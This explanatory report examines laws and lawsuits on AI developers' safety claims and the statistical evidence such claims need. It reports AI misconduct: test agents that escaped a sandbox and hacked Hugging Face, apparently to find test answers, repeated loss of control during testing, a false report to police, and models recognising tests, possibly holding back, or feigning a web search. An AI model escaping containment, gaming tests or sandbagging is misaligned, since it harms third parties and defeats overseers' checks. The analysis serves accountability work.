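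*Catastrophic risk* here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The ban would therefore cover a statement that a model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, but not a claimed hallucination rate or a promise that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers.

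Under SB 53, a developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company announces that its tests found no sign of danger, and its executives sincerely believe this, but nobody has checked whether the tests ran. The Sherley Amendment of 1912 would have protected the company because its executives did not intend fraud. SB 53 probably would not, because publishing a test result without checking that the test ran is hardly reasonable.

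The law does not specify who has to prove good faith. In California, each side normally has to prove the facts its case depends on. The state would have to prove that a statement was false or misleading and that it mattered, and the developer would probably have to prove its good faith and its reasons. But a developer could argue that the ban does not apply to good-faith statements at all, so the state must first disprove good faith. The law is more explicit in its section on whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to his punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished him anyway.

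SB 53 is also weaker than the FTC's reasonable-basis rule, which sellers break if they make a claim without adequate evidence, even if the claim is true. A developer that made a claim about its safeguards without such evidence would probably not violate SB 53 if the claim turned out to be true.

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that made a false statement would face no fine under this law.

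A developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a separate violation, and the good-faith exception does not apply to it. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The approach works badly when frameworks are loosely worded, as most of the published ones are.

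The state also has to find out what happened inside the company. SB 53 lets developers black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must keep the full versions for five years. The law also protects employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents if they report violations to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that these violations include false statements about a framework. An employee may be the only person who knows that a system card describes a test inaccurately. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the legislature had removed a requirement for independent audits and that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert.

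### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) shows that the act's bans and good-faith exception have almost the same wording as California's, so the burden of proof is likely to be the same. Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first. New York seems to be preparing to use the law. Attorney General Letitia James announced a special AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers must register with the state by January 1.

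Illinois copied the bans, the exception and New York's penalties, and added an audit requirement that neither of the other states has. From 2028, a large developer must pay for an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will check only whether the company followed its own framework, not whether its safeguards work. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that auditors cannot verify vague commitments, such as a statement that a company "may" consult outside experts.

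Congress could override all three laws, and SB 53 itself gives way to any federal law that preempts it. In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would also override state laws, but would give developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, although a federal standard is possible.

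### Europe

The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees the three state laws together as resembling the European Union's AI Act. The EU relies on two laws that place more of the burden of proof on the company, and it has no ban worded like California's.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or by showing the European Commission that they have another adequate method. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This includes fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but that rule doesn't cover what developers tell the public.

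The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to statements companies make to the public. A statement breaks the rules if it is false or likely to deceive the average consumer, and is also likely to change what he decides to buy. A court or national authority can order the company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. This is close to the FTC's rule. The directive also covers a company that advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it. Its main limit is that it covers only statements made in selling to consumers, which may exclude a technical report written for researchers.

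| Law | Who enforces it | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Attorney general | State: the statement was materially false or misleading. Developer, probably: it had good faith and reasonable grounds. |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Attorney general | Same as California |
| FTC Act | FTC | FTC: the seller lacked adequate evidence for a claim that mattered to buyers. |
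| EU AI Act | European Commission | Developer: it has an adequate method for dealing with serious risks. |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | National authorities and courts | Company, if ordered: its factual claims are accurate. |

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards the framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

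OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on tests it considered a reasonable substitute.

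Critics disagreed on both points. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

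The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, so its complaint depends on the attorney general, who could bring either of two charges. If he charged OpenAI with making a misleading statement about its compliance, he would have to prove that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI implied otherwise. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had read the framework reasonably. The charge of failing to follow the framework looks stronger, because good faith would be no defense and the case would depend on what the framework meant.

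A ruling would decide whether unclear wording counts against the company that wrote it. In the IntelliVision case, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC counted an undefined word against the company. Under SB 53's exception, unclear wording could instead help a company, which needs only one reasonable reading that it sincerely held. That would reward developers for writing vague frameworks. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

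### The states' suits over ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 under common law and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The attorney general called it the first lawsuit by any state against OpenAI and Altman, and accused them of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Arizona appears to be treating the matter as deception about ChatGPT's safety, judging by the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

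Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the states allege ChatGPT harms children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and has coached people to hurt or kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

State consumer laws differ in detail, but a state generally has to prove that a company's statements were likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that mattered to them. It usually doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and Arizona's law applies whether or not anyone was misled. On a deception charge, then, a state would have to show that OpenAI's public statements about safety didn't match how ChatGPT behaved. It would not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which would be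 very hard to prove.

The states' main difficulty will be showing that OpenAI's assurances were claims of fact. A promise that a chatbot has parental controls is easy to check. "We take safety seriously" sounds more like puffery, although parents who read it next to a description of safeguards for teenagers might reasonably take it as a claim of fact. A ruling would help to separate factual claims from puffery in statements about a product that people use, but it would settle much less about what developers say about their internal tests.

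### The breach of Hugging Face and the FTC's inquiry

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". Experimental models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep a model off the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software weakness to get into Hugging Face's servers. The models ran as *agents*, programs that act with little human direction, and about 700 agents attacked the site over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

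The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that customers use. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. In a report on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research systems. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring.

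The FTC was already investigating AI companies that summer. On October 15 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) cites Axios's reporting that the demands cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Axios also reported that the FTC wanted marketing materials.

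The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and a subpoena is not an accusation. But an investigator would need marketing materials and records of safety incidents to compare what a company said with what it knew. If the FTC did bring a case, it could rely on its reasonable-basis rule instead of proving that a safety claim was false.

The FTC would still have to show that the claim was material to buyers. Challenges to most of the Prevagen statements failed on this point, and it could well decide a case about testing. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners might not care how its maker tests unreleased models. A business that lets an AI agent work inside its network probably would, because the agent could do to the business what other agents did to Hugging Face.

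### The suit against five developers

In mid-November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, then turns to the developers' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. In a November filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

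The groups argue that these warnings are correct and that the developers are continuing even though they know they cannot reliably control their systems. The smaller incidents the groups cite include a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. The groups are seeking a court order rather than money.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To sue under it, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it spent its own resources responding to the practice, and campaign groups are likely to rely on that ruling. They would then have to prove that developing these models is unlawful or unfair, and California courts have used several definitions of "unfair".

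If the groups also argued that a developer had made false claims, they would have to prove it themselves. In 2003 the National Council Against Health Fraud argued before a California appeals court that a maker of homeopathic remedies it had sued should have to prove its products worked. The court disagreed, holding that a private plaintiff must prove an advertisement false or misleading, and that only public officials may demand the seller's evidence. A campaign group would have trouble proving this against an AI developer because it has no access to the company's records before it sues.

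A win for Public Citizen would establish that a court can restrict how companies develop AI because of the risks they admit. It would settle little about whether the companies' assurances were honest. It could also give companies a reason to admit less, since the plaintiffs are using their warnings as evidence. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagree about whether that law also discourages companies from admitting risks.

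### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. The lawsuit is the most direct test so far of a developer's statements about its safety testing. Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that two kinds of assurance from OpenAI were misleading: that it monitored its models robustly, and that it tested them in sandboxes secure enough to stop them breaking out and doing damage. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

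In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI's practice was different. It says that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organizations' systems. OpenAI then learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

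The complaint also criticizes OpenAI for testing experimental models without the safeguards it uses in its public ones. That is weaker evidence of carelessness, because a developer has to remove safeguards to measure how dangerous a model is, or the score will be too low. But testing without safeguards makes a secure sandbox more important.

OpenAI admitted to the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The gap does not by itself prove deception. SB 53 requires companies to report loss of control mainly when it causes death or injury, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report most of the others. The gap would be more damaging if OpenAI had implied that it knew of only 27 incidents. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of every incident.

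The complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, and its caption does not cite SB 53. The state has good reasons to prefer the older Unfair Competition Law. That law applies to misleading statements about any subject, so the state need not connect an assurance about sandboxes to an incident with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also has no good-faith exception. The state must prove that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on its statements.

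The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but violations can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting misleading communications individually. Against one defendant, 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

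To win its nuisance claim, the state has to prove that OpenAI's testing interferes substantially and unreasonably with rights the public shares, such as using the internet safely. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. If the state won on this claim alone, the court could order safer testing without deciding whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

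OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions. He added that it would keep working with the attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards.

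A company can mislead people about a problem that its competitors share, so even if other labs do have the same problem, that does not answer the charge of deception. The reports are a better answer, because in them OpenAI disclosed a good deal about a serious failure, including facts that the state is now using against it. But the reports came after the attack, and the state is challenging what OpenAI said before it.

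OpenAI could also reasonably argue that "robust" is too vague to be a claim of fact, or that nobody would take a statement about good security as a guarantee against failure. One breach does not show that a company had no security, so the state's case will depend on internal records from the weeks before the attack. If staff had seen agents escape and the company kept describing its sandboxes as secure, the statement was misleading when OpenAI made it.

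Consumer law may also apply to statements about a company's conduct instead of its product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that press releases and letters defending the treatment of workers in Nike's overseas factories can be commercial speech, so the company is liable if they are false or misleading. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the issue. OpenAI may raise the free-speech argument again, and its blog posts on safety research look less like advertising than "clinically shown" on a pill bottle.

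If California wins on deception, developers that publicly describe their internal testing will have to do what they describe, even if no product was involved. If the judge finds the assurances too vague, developers will face less legal risk using words like "robust" than giving a figure or naming a procedure. The parties may also settle, as most companies in the FTC's AI cases have done. OpenAI might then have to change its testing and its statements, but no court would have decided what evidence those statements required.

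## What evidence would support an AI claim?

Under the FTC's reasonable-basis rule, how much evidence an AI developer needs depends partly on what experts expect. AI researchers are still working that out, but much of it is ordinary statistics that a developer could apply today.

### Reliability: how many trials

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials of a system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate the developer has to allow for is the one that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

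(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that its system fails no more than about once in 100 trials. Pieces Technologies advertised that its hospital software made fewer than one severe error in 100,000, and supporting that claim would take about 300,000 trials without a severe error. If one occurred, the developer would need about 474,000 trials.

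The system also has to be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in 200,000 trials, half the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, would get through 300,000 trials without a failure only about 22 percent of the time. Measuring a failure rate takes even more trials than showing that it is below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes about ten million trials to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

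More modest claims are practical to test. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a customer-support system that answers billing questions. The operator requires 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong billing advice or a false report that the problem was solved. About 120 test conversations with no serious failures would be enough.

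### Independence, realistic use and the judge

Trials are independent if the result of one tells you nothing about the next. Suppose a developer tests 300,000 hospital summaries, ten for each of 30,000 patients. A confusing record might spoil all ten summaries for that patient, so the developer has less evidence than the total suggests. A standard correction replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly results in the same group go together. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.5, the 300,000 summaries count as about 54,500. A clean run then supports a claim of about 5.5 failures in 100,000, not 1.

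The trials must also resemble customers' work. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 90.9 percent of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. A customer whose work is four-fifths like the first test and one-fifth like the second would get about 84 percent correct answers, and a customer with the opposite mix would get about 62 percent. A developer therefore can't honestly advertise one accuracy figure without saying whose work it describes.

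Rare failures make AI claims harder to verify because they tend to cluster on particular inputs. Kim and colleagues gave small models school arithmetic problems while varying the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the failures by a small OpenAI model involved the fraction 2/7. The model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A tester who left out that fraction would have missed most of the failures.

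Clustering can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Kim and colleagues searched for inputs that caused trouble, tested those more often, and gave them less weight so that the final estimate reflected the original mix of inputs. In the best case, this cut the number of trials 156-fold. But a tester has to know how often each input comes up in real use, which is easy for arithmetic problems the researchers generated themselves and hard for hospital records.

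Someone also has to decide which answers are failures. For 300,000 trials, that usually means another AI model, with people checking a sample. If this judge catches only 80 percent of real failures, the developer needs about 375,000 apparently clean trials instead of 300,000. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, people will have to review about 300 false alarms in 300,000 trials. Agreement from a second AI judge isn't enough because, as Zhao points out, the two may share a bias. The developer needs some cases that experts have checked, and should publish how often the judge got those wrong.

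### Capability: the best of many scores

The gain from reporting the best of several scores, as companies could on Chatbot Arena, is easy to calculate for an ordinary benchmark. On a 400-question benchmark, a model that can answer 70 percent of such questions will often score a few percentage points higher or lower by luck. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. The table gives the average gain from reporting the best score among several equally good versions, if their scores vary independently.

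| Versions tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Average best score for a true 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.5% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 74.6% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75.7% |

The table includes 27 because Meta tested that many versions before releasing Llama 4. Versions of one model usually do well on the same questions, so the luck in their scores is partly correlated and the real advantage on a fixed benchmark would be smaller.

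The simplest remedy is to name the version and settings before testing, so that the developer has one score that nobody chose for being high. A developer can still try 27 versions and then test the winner on fresh questions, where its average score will fall back to 70 percent. Either way, readers need proof of what the developer decided beforehand, so the plan has to go somewhere the developer can't quietly change it.

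Medical researchers publicly register a trial before it starts, including the main outcome they will measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. The US government's trial register opened in 2000, and only 2 of the 25 later trials did. Patients in later trials probably also had better ordinary treatment, which is harder to improve on. But the size of the drop suggests that some of the earlier successes came from researchers being free to choose the outcome afterwards.

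Registration works only if researchers do it. Leading medical journals began requiring it in 2005, yet *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of earlier surveys, estimates that only about 65 percent of trials that started enrolling patients after that year were registered. A company could also run several trials and publish only the favorable one, a practice that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a threat to AI research.

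Some AI researchers have begun to register their tests. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered its final method on March 25, 2026, along with rules for which future models would count. It then tested six models that had not existed when it registered, so nobody could have adjusted the method to suit them.

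OpenAI researchers have also registered predictions about one of the company's own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave before it was released, by replaying the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the next reply. After the release, but before looking at the results, they improved the method and registered new predictions. They later found and corrected two errors in their analysis, both of which had favored their method.

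The strength of the evidence that the method beat OpenAI's existing tests changed at each stage. If the two were equally good, a result at least as favorable would have turned up 13 percent of the time with the first predictions, 0.6 percent with the second and 4.7 percent after the corrections. Registration let readers see each change the researchers made to their analysis and judge the final result as borderline.

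### Safety: proving that a model cannot do something

A developer can prove that a model can write a working computer program by showing the program. But a developer can't completely prove that a model is unable to help someone make a biological weapon, however many attempts fail, because a single success would disprove the claim.

Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a dangerous task 20 times and it fails every time. The formula for clean runs, with success in place of failure, gives an upper limit on the model's success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within five attempts. Testers would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures, to lower the limit to 1 percent, which may be impractical if each attempt takes hours and an expert has to grade it.

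Even 300 failures by testers are weak evidence that an attacker who is better at using the model would also fail. Reliability tests can copy what ordinary customers do, but an attacker will look for whatever works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behavior testers find as only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability.

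Testers can make a model's failure on a capability test more informative by using good elicitation with the safeguards off and by running the same procedure on a model already known to have the ability. If the procedure doesn't detect the ability in that model, the new model's failure isn't evidence that it lacks the ability. Easy tasks also help. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus probably can't guide someone through modifying one, but a model that fails a very hard test may still be able to help with the easier steps.

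Evidence from tests assumes that the model tries. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, and asked whether each came from a test or a real conversation. For every kind of standard test, it correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts, and it mistook about 5 percent of real conversations for tests. Some clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. The researchers asked the model to judge, so the result doesn't show that it always notices a test unprompted, or that it behaves better when it does. But a developer can't assume that it behaves the same in tests as in real use.

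Developers often check whether a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this method but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Some clues that a situation is a test may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many dangerous situations don't yet arise in ordinary use, so a model could reasonably suspect that any such situation is a test.

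Replaying real conversations avoids most of these clues, and Williams and colleagues found that the model's signs of suspicion were close to those in real use. For misbehavior whose frequency changed noticeably between versions, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests. But its estimates of frequency can be far off. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and later found a rate of 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real service.

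The method is also weak at detecting rare faults. The researchers' audit of about 700,000 real conversations after the release found no new kind of misbehavior. Assuming that the audit would catch any new fault that appeared at least ten times, and allowing for up to ten different faults, they could rule out only faults more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. The audit is therefore useful evidence about everyday misbehavior, but it provides almost none about a catastrophe that might happen once in ten million conversations.

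### Safety cases

A test result supports a safety claim only if several other assumptions hold. A *safety case* is a document that sets out the whole argument for a safety claim, with evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It later spread to other industries where failures can kill people. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks.

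A simplified case for "this model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons" might rest on these claims:

1. The tests cover the steps where a novice would need help.
2. The testers got the model's best performance, or close to it.
3. The model did not hold back because it recognized a test.
4. Experts agree that a model with these scores would give little help.
5. The company is releasing the same model that it tested.

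If any of these premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, however good the evidence for the others. Writing them down shows an outside reader what to check.

The evidence also depends on which argument the company makes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes a model that is incapable of serious harm from one that is capable but restricted. A company that relies on restrictions has to show that its safeguards resist attack, and that nobody will steal the model and remove them. The paper illustrates the incapability argument with the claim that a system is incapable "regardless of how it is modified or used", supported by evidence that training made it refuse forbidden requests. This evidence doesn't establish the claim, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer, and someone who obtains the model could train it to stop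 refusing.

Feakins and colleagues object more generally that AI safety cases mostly try to show that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test their engines too, but they also justify the design choices that make a failure unlikely, and they update the safety case until the aircraft goes out of service. For an AI developer, this would mean explaining, for example, what dangerous material it removed from the training data, and collecting evidence after release as well.

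The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that safety cases are useful and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. He has a point, because a company that has decided to release a model can easily write a safety case for releasing it. Engineers call the result "paper safety". A safety case adds no evidence, so its value depends on whether someone with access to the company's records looks for weak steps in its argument.

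### When proof expires

Evidence about a medicine stays relevant as long as its formula stays the same, but Peruna's maker changed the formula. AI services change far more often, usually under the same name.

Zhao lists the parts of a service that a reliability test covers, including the model, the hidden instructions the company gives it, the documents it can search, its filters, and the system that decides which model answers a request. Changing any of them can change the results. A model that failed at a dangerous task may succeed once it can search the web or run programs. Even an improvement can make old evidence outdated, since a stricter filter may block more harmful requests but also refuse more legitimate ones.

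Evidence can also go out of date when the company changes nothing. Customers may start using the service for different work, or someone may find a better way to get past its safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that rates of a given kind of misbehavior often varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next. OpenAI had also updated its hidden instructions and made other adjustments during that time, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the variation came from users.

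Repeating 300,000 trials after every small update would be unreasonable. Zhao suggests light monitoring between updates and full testing after material changes. The developer should decide in advance what counts as material, because after an expensive test it will be tempted to call every change minor.

### What a developer should publish

Readers can apply these checks only if they know how the developer ran its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed with advice from 23 experts, including some at AI companies. A report that meets the standard states which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, how they tried to get the model's best performance and how many times they ran the test. It also gives the highest score as well as the average, since one dangerous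 answer can do harm even if the typical answer is useless.

Under STREAM, a developer also has to say what result would have changed its conclusion. To get full marks, it must say whether it registered that rule beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a company tells the British and American government AI institutes that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. One is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. The company couldn't change the conditions after seeing the scores. Where details would help someone build a weapon, the developer can give them to an independent reviewer and publish that reviewer's statement instead.

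The reports that Stein-Perlman criticized mostly lacked such a rule. A company has good reason to avoid one, because a published threshold can force it to delay a release.

Other proposals cover tests on any subject. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has reporters state what claim a test is meant to support and whether its designers registered their plan before building the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tried. Vishwarupe and colleagues want every safety claim in a paper listed with its scope, such as whether the researchers tested the released product or an earlier version.

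Companies already publish some of this, but not consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined three reports from spring 2025 and found that each included some of the STREAM details, but a few details appeared in none of them. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard measures only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a test that any model would pass.

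The table lists the minimum evidence a careful developer should have for each kind of claim. A statement that testing took place is an establishment claim, so the developer needs the tests that the statement describes.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What to disclose | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: "fewer than 1 serious error in 100,000" | About 300,000 failure-free independent trials that resemble customers' use, or about 474,000 with one failure | What counts as a serious error, where the trials came from, who judged them and how often the judge was wrong | After a change to the model, its instructions or its data, or to what customers use it for |
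| Capability: "scores 75 percent on this benchmark" | A test of a version and settings chosen in advance, or a retest of the best version on new questions | How many versions and settings the developer tried, the tools used and the margin of error | With each new version, or if the questions may have entered the training data |
| Inability: "cannot help make a biological weapon" | Repeated failure on relevant tasks with expert prompting and safeguards off, evidence that the method finds the ability in models that have it, and checks that the model did not hold back | The number of attempts, the effort made and the result that would have changed the conclusion, with dangerous details going to an independent reviewer | After a change to the model or its tools, or when better prompting methods appear |
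| Safeguards: "our filters block dangerous requests" | Sustained attacks by skilled testers on the system as released, and evidence that the model is secure against theft | Which safeguards were on, how long the attackers had and how often they succeeded | After any change to the safeguards, or when someone finds a new method of attack |
| Testing: "we tested for this before release" | Dated records showing that the tests ran as described | Who ran them, on which version, and all the results, including unfavorable ones | Before repeating the statement about a new version |

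## Who should check AI claims, and when?

Good evidence does little for buyers if nobody outside the company examines it. A regulator could demand the evidence, a rival could dispute the claim, the company could let in an auditor, or the state could block a release until it had seen proof. The table compares these four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the evidence | Who sees it | When they check | Cost |
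|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file that regulators can demand | The developer | The regulator, in private | After the claim, if something prompts an inquiry | Record-keeping, and the regulator's staff time |
| Complaints from rivals to an industry forum | The developer | The forum's reviewers | After the claim, if a rival objects | Lawyers and experts for both companies |
| Independent audits | The developer, which gives auditors access | The auditors, while the public reads a summary | Before or after release, and again after changes | Roughly $300,000 to several million dollars a year |
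| State approval | The developer, which submits it to an agency | The agency, and the public if the agency publishes it | Before release | Tests, review staff and delay |

### A file that regulators can demand

Under the FTC's reasonable-basis rule, the seller keeps its evidence, and the FTC asks for it when it doubts a claim. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors stricter control of AI companies, noted in 2024 that the FTC could already apply this power to AI developers' claims about their products. The arrangement requires little extra work, because a careful company already has the evidence and the FTC reads only the files it has reason to open.

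According to AI Now, regulators usually investigate in response to bad press, audits by outside researchers, whistleblowers or consumer complaints. AI Now objects that relying on these leaves the hardest work to people with few resources, and that enforcement often comes too late to repair the harm.

The arrangement works well enough for a claim like Workado's, which outsiders could test for themselves. But a regulator may learn of a problem with a claim about internal testing only when an employee speaks up or something goes badly wrong. California announced its investigation of OpenAI about two months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

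### Complaints from rivals

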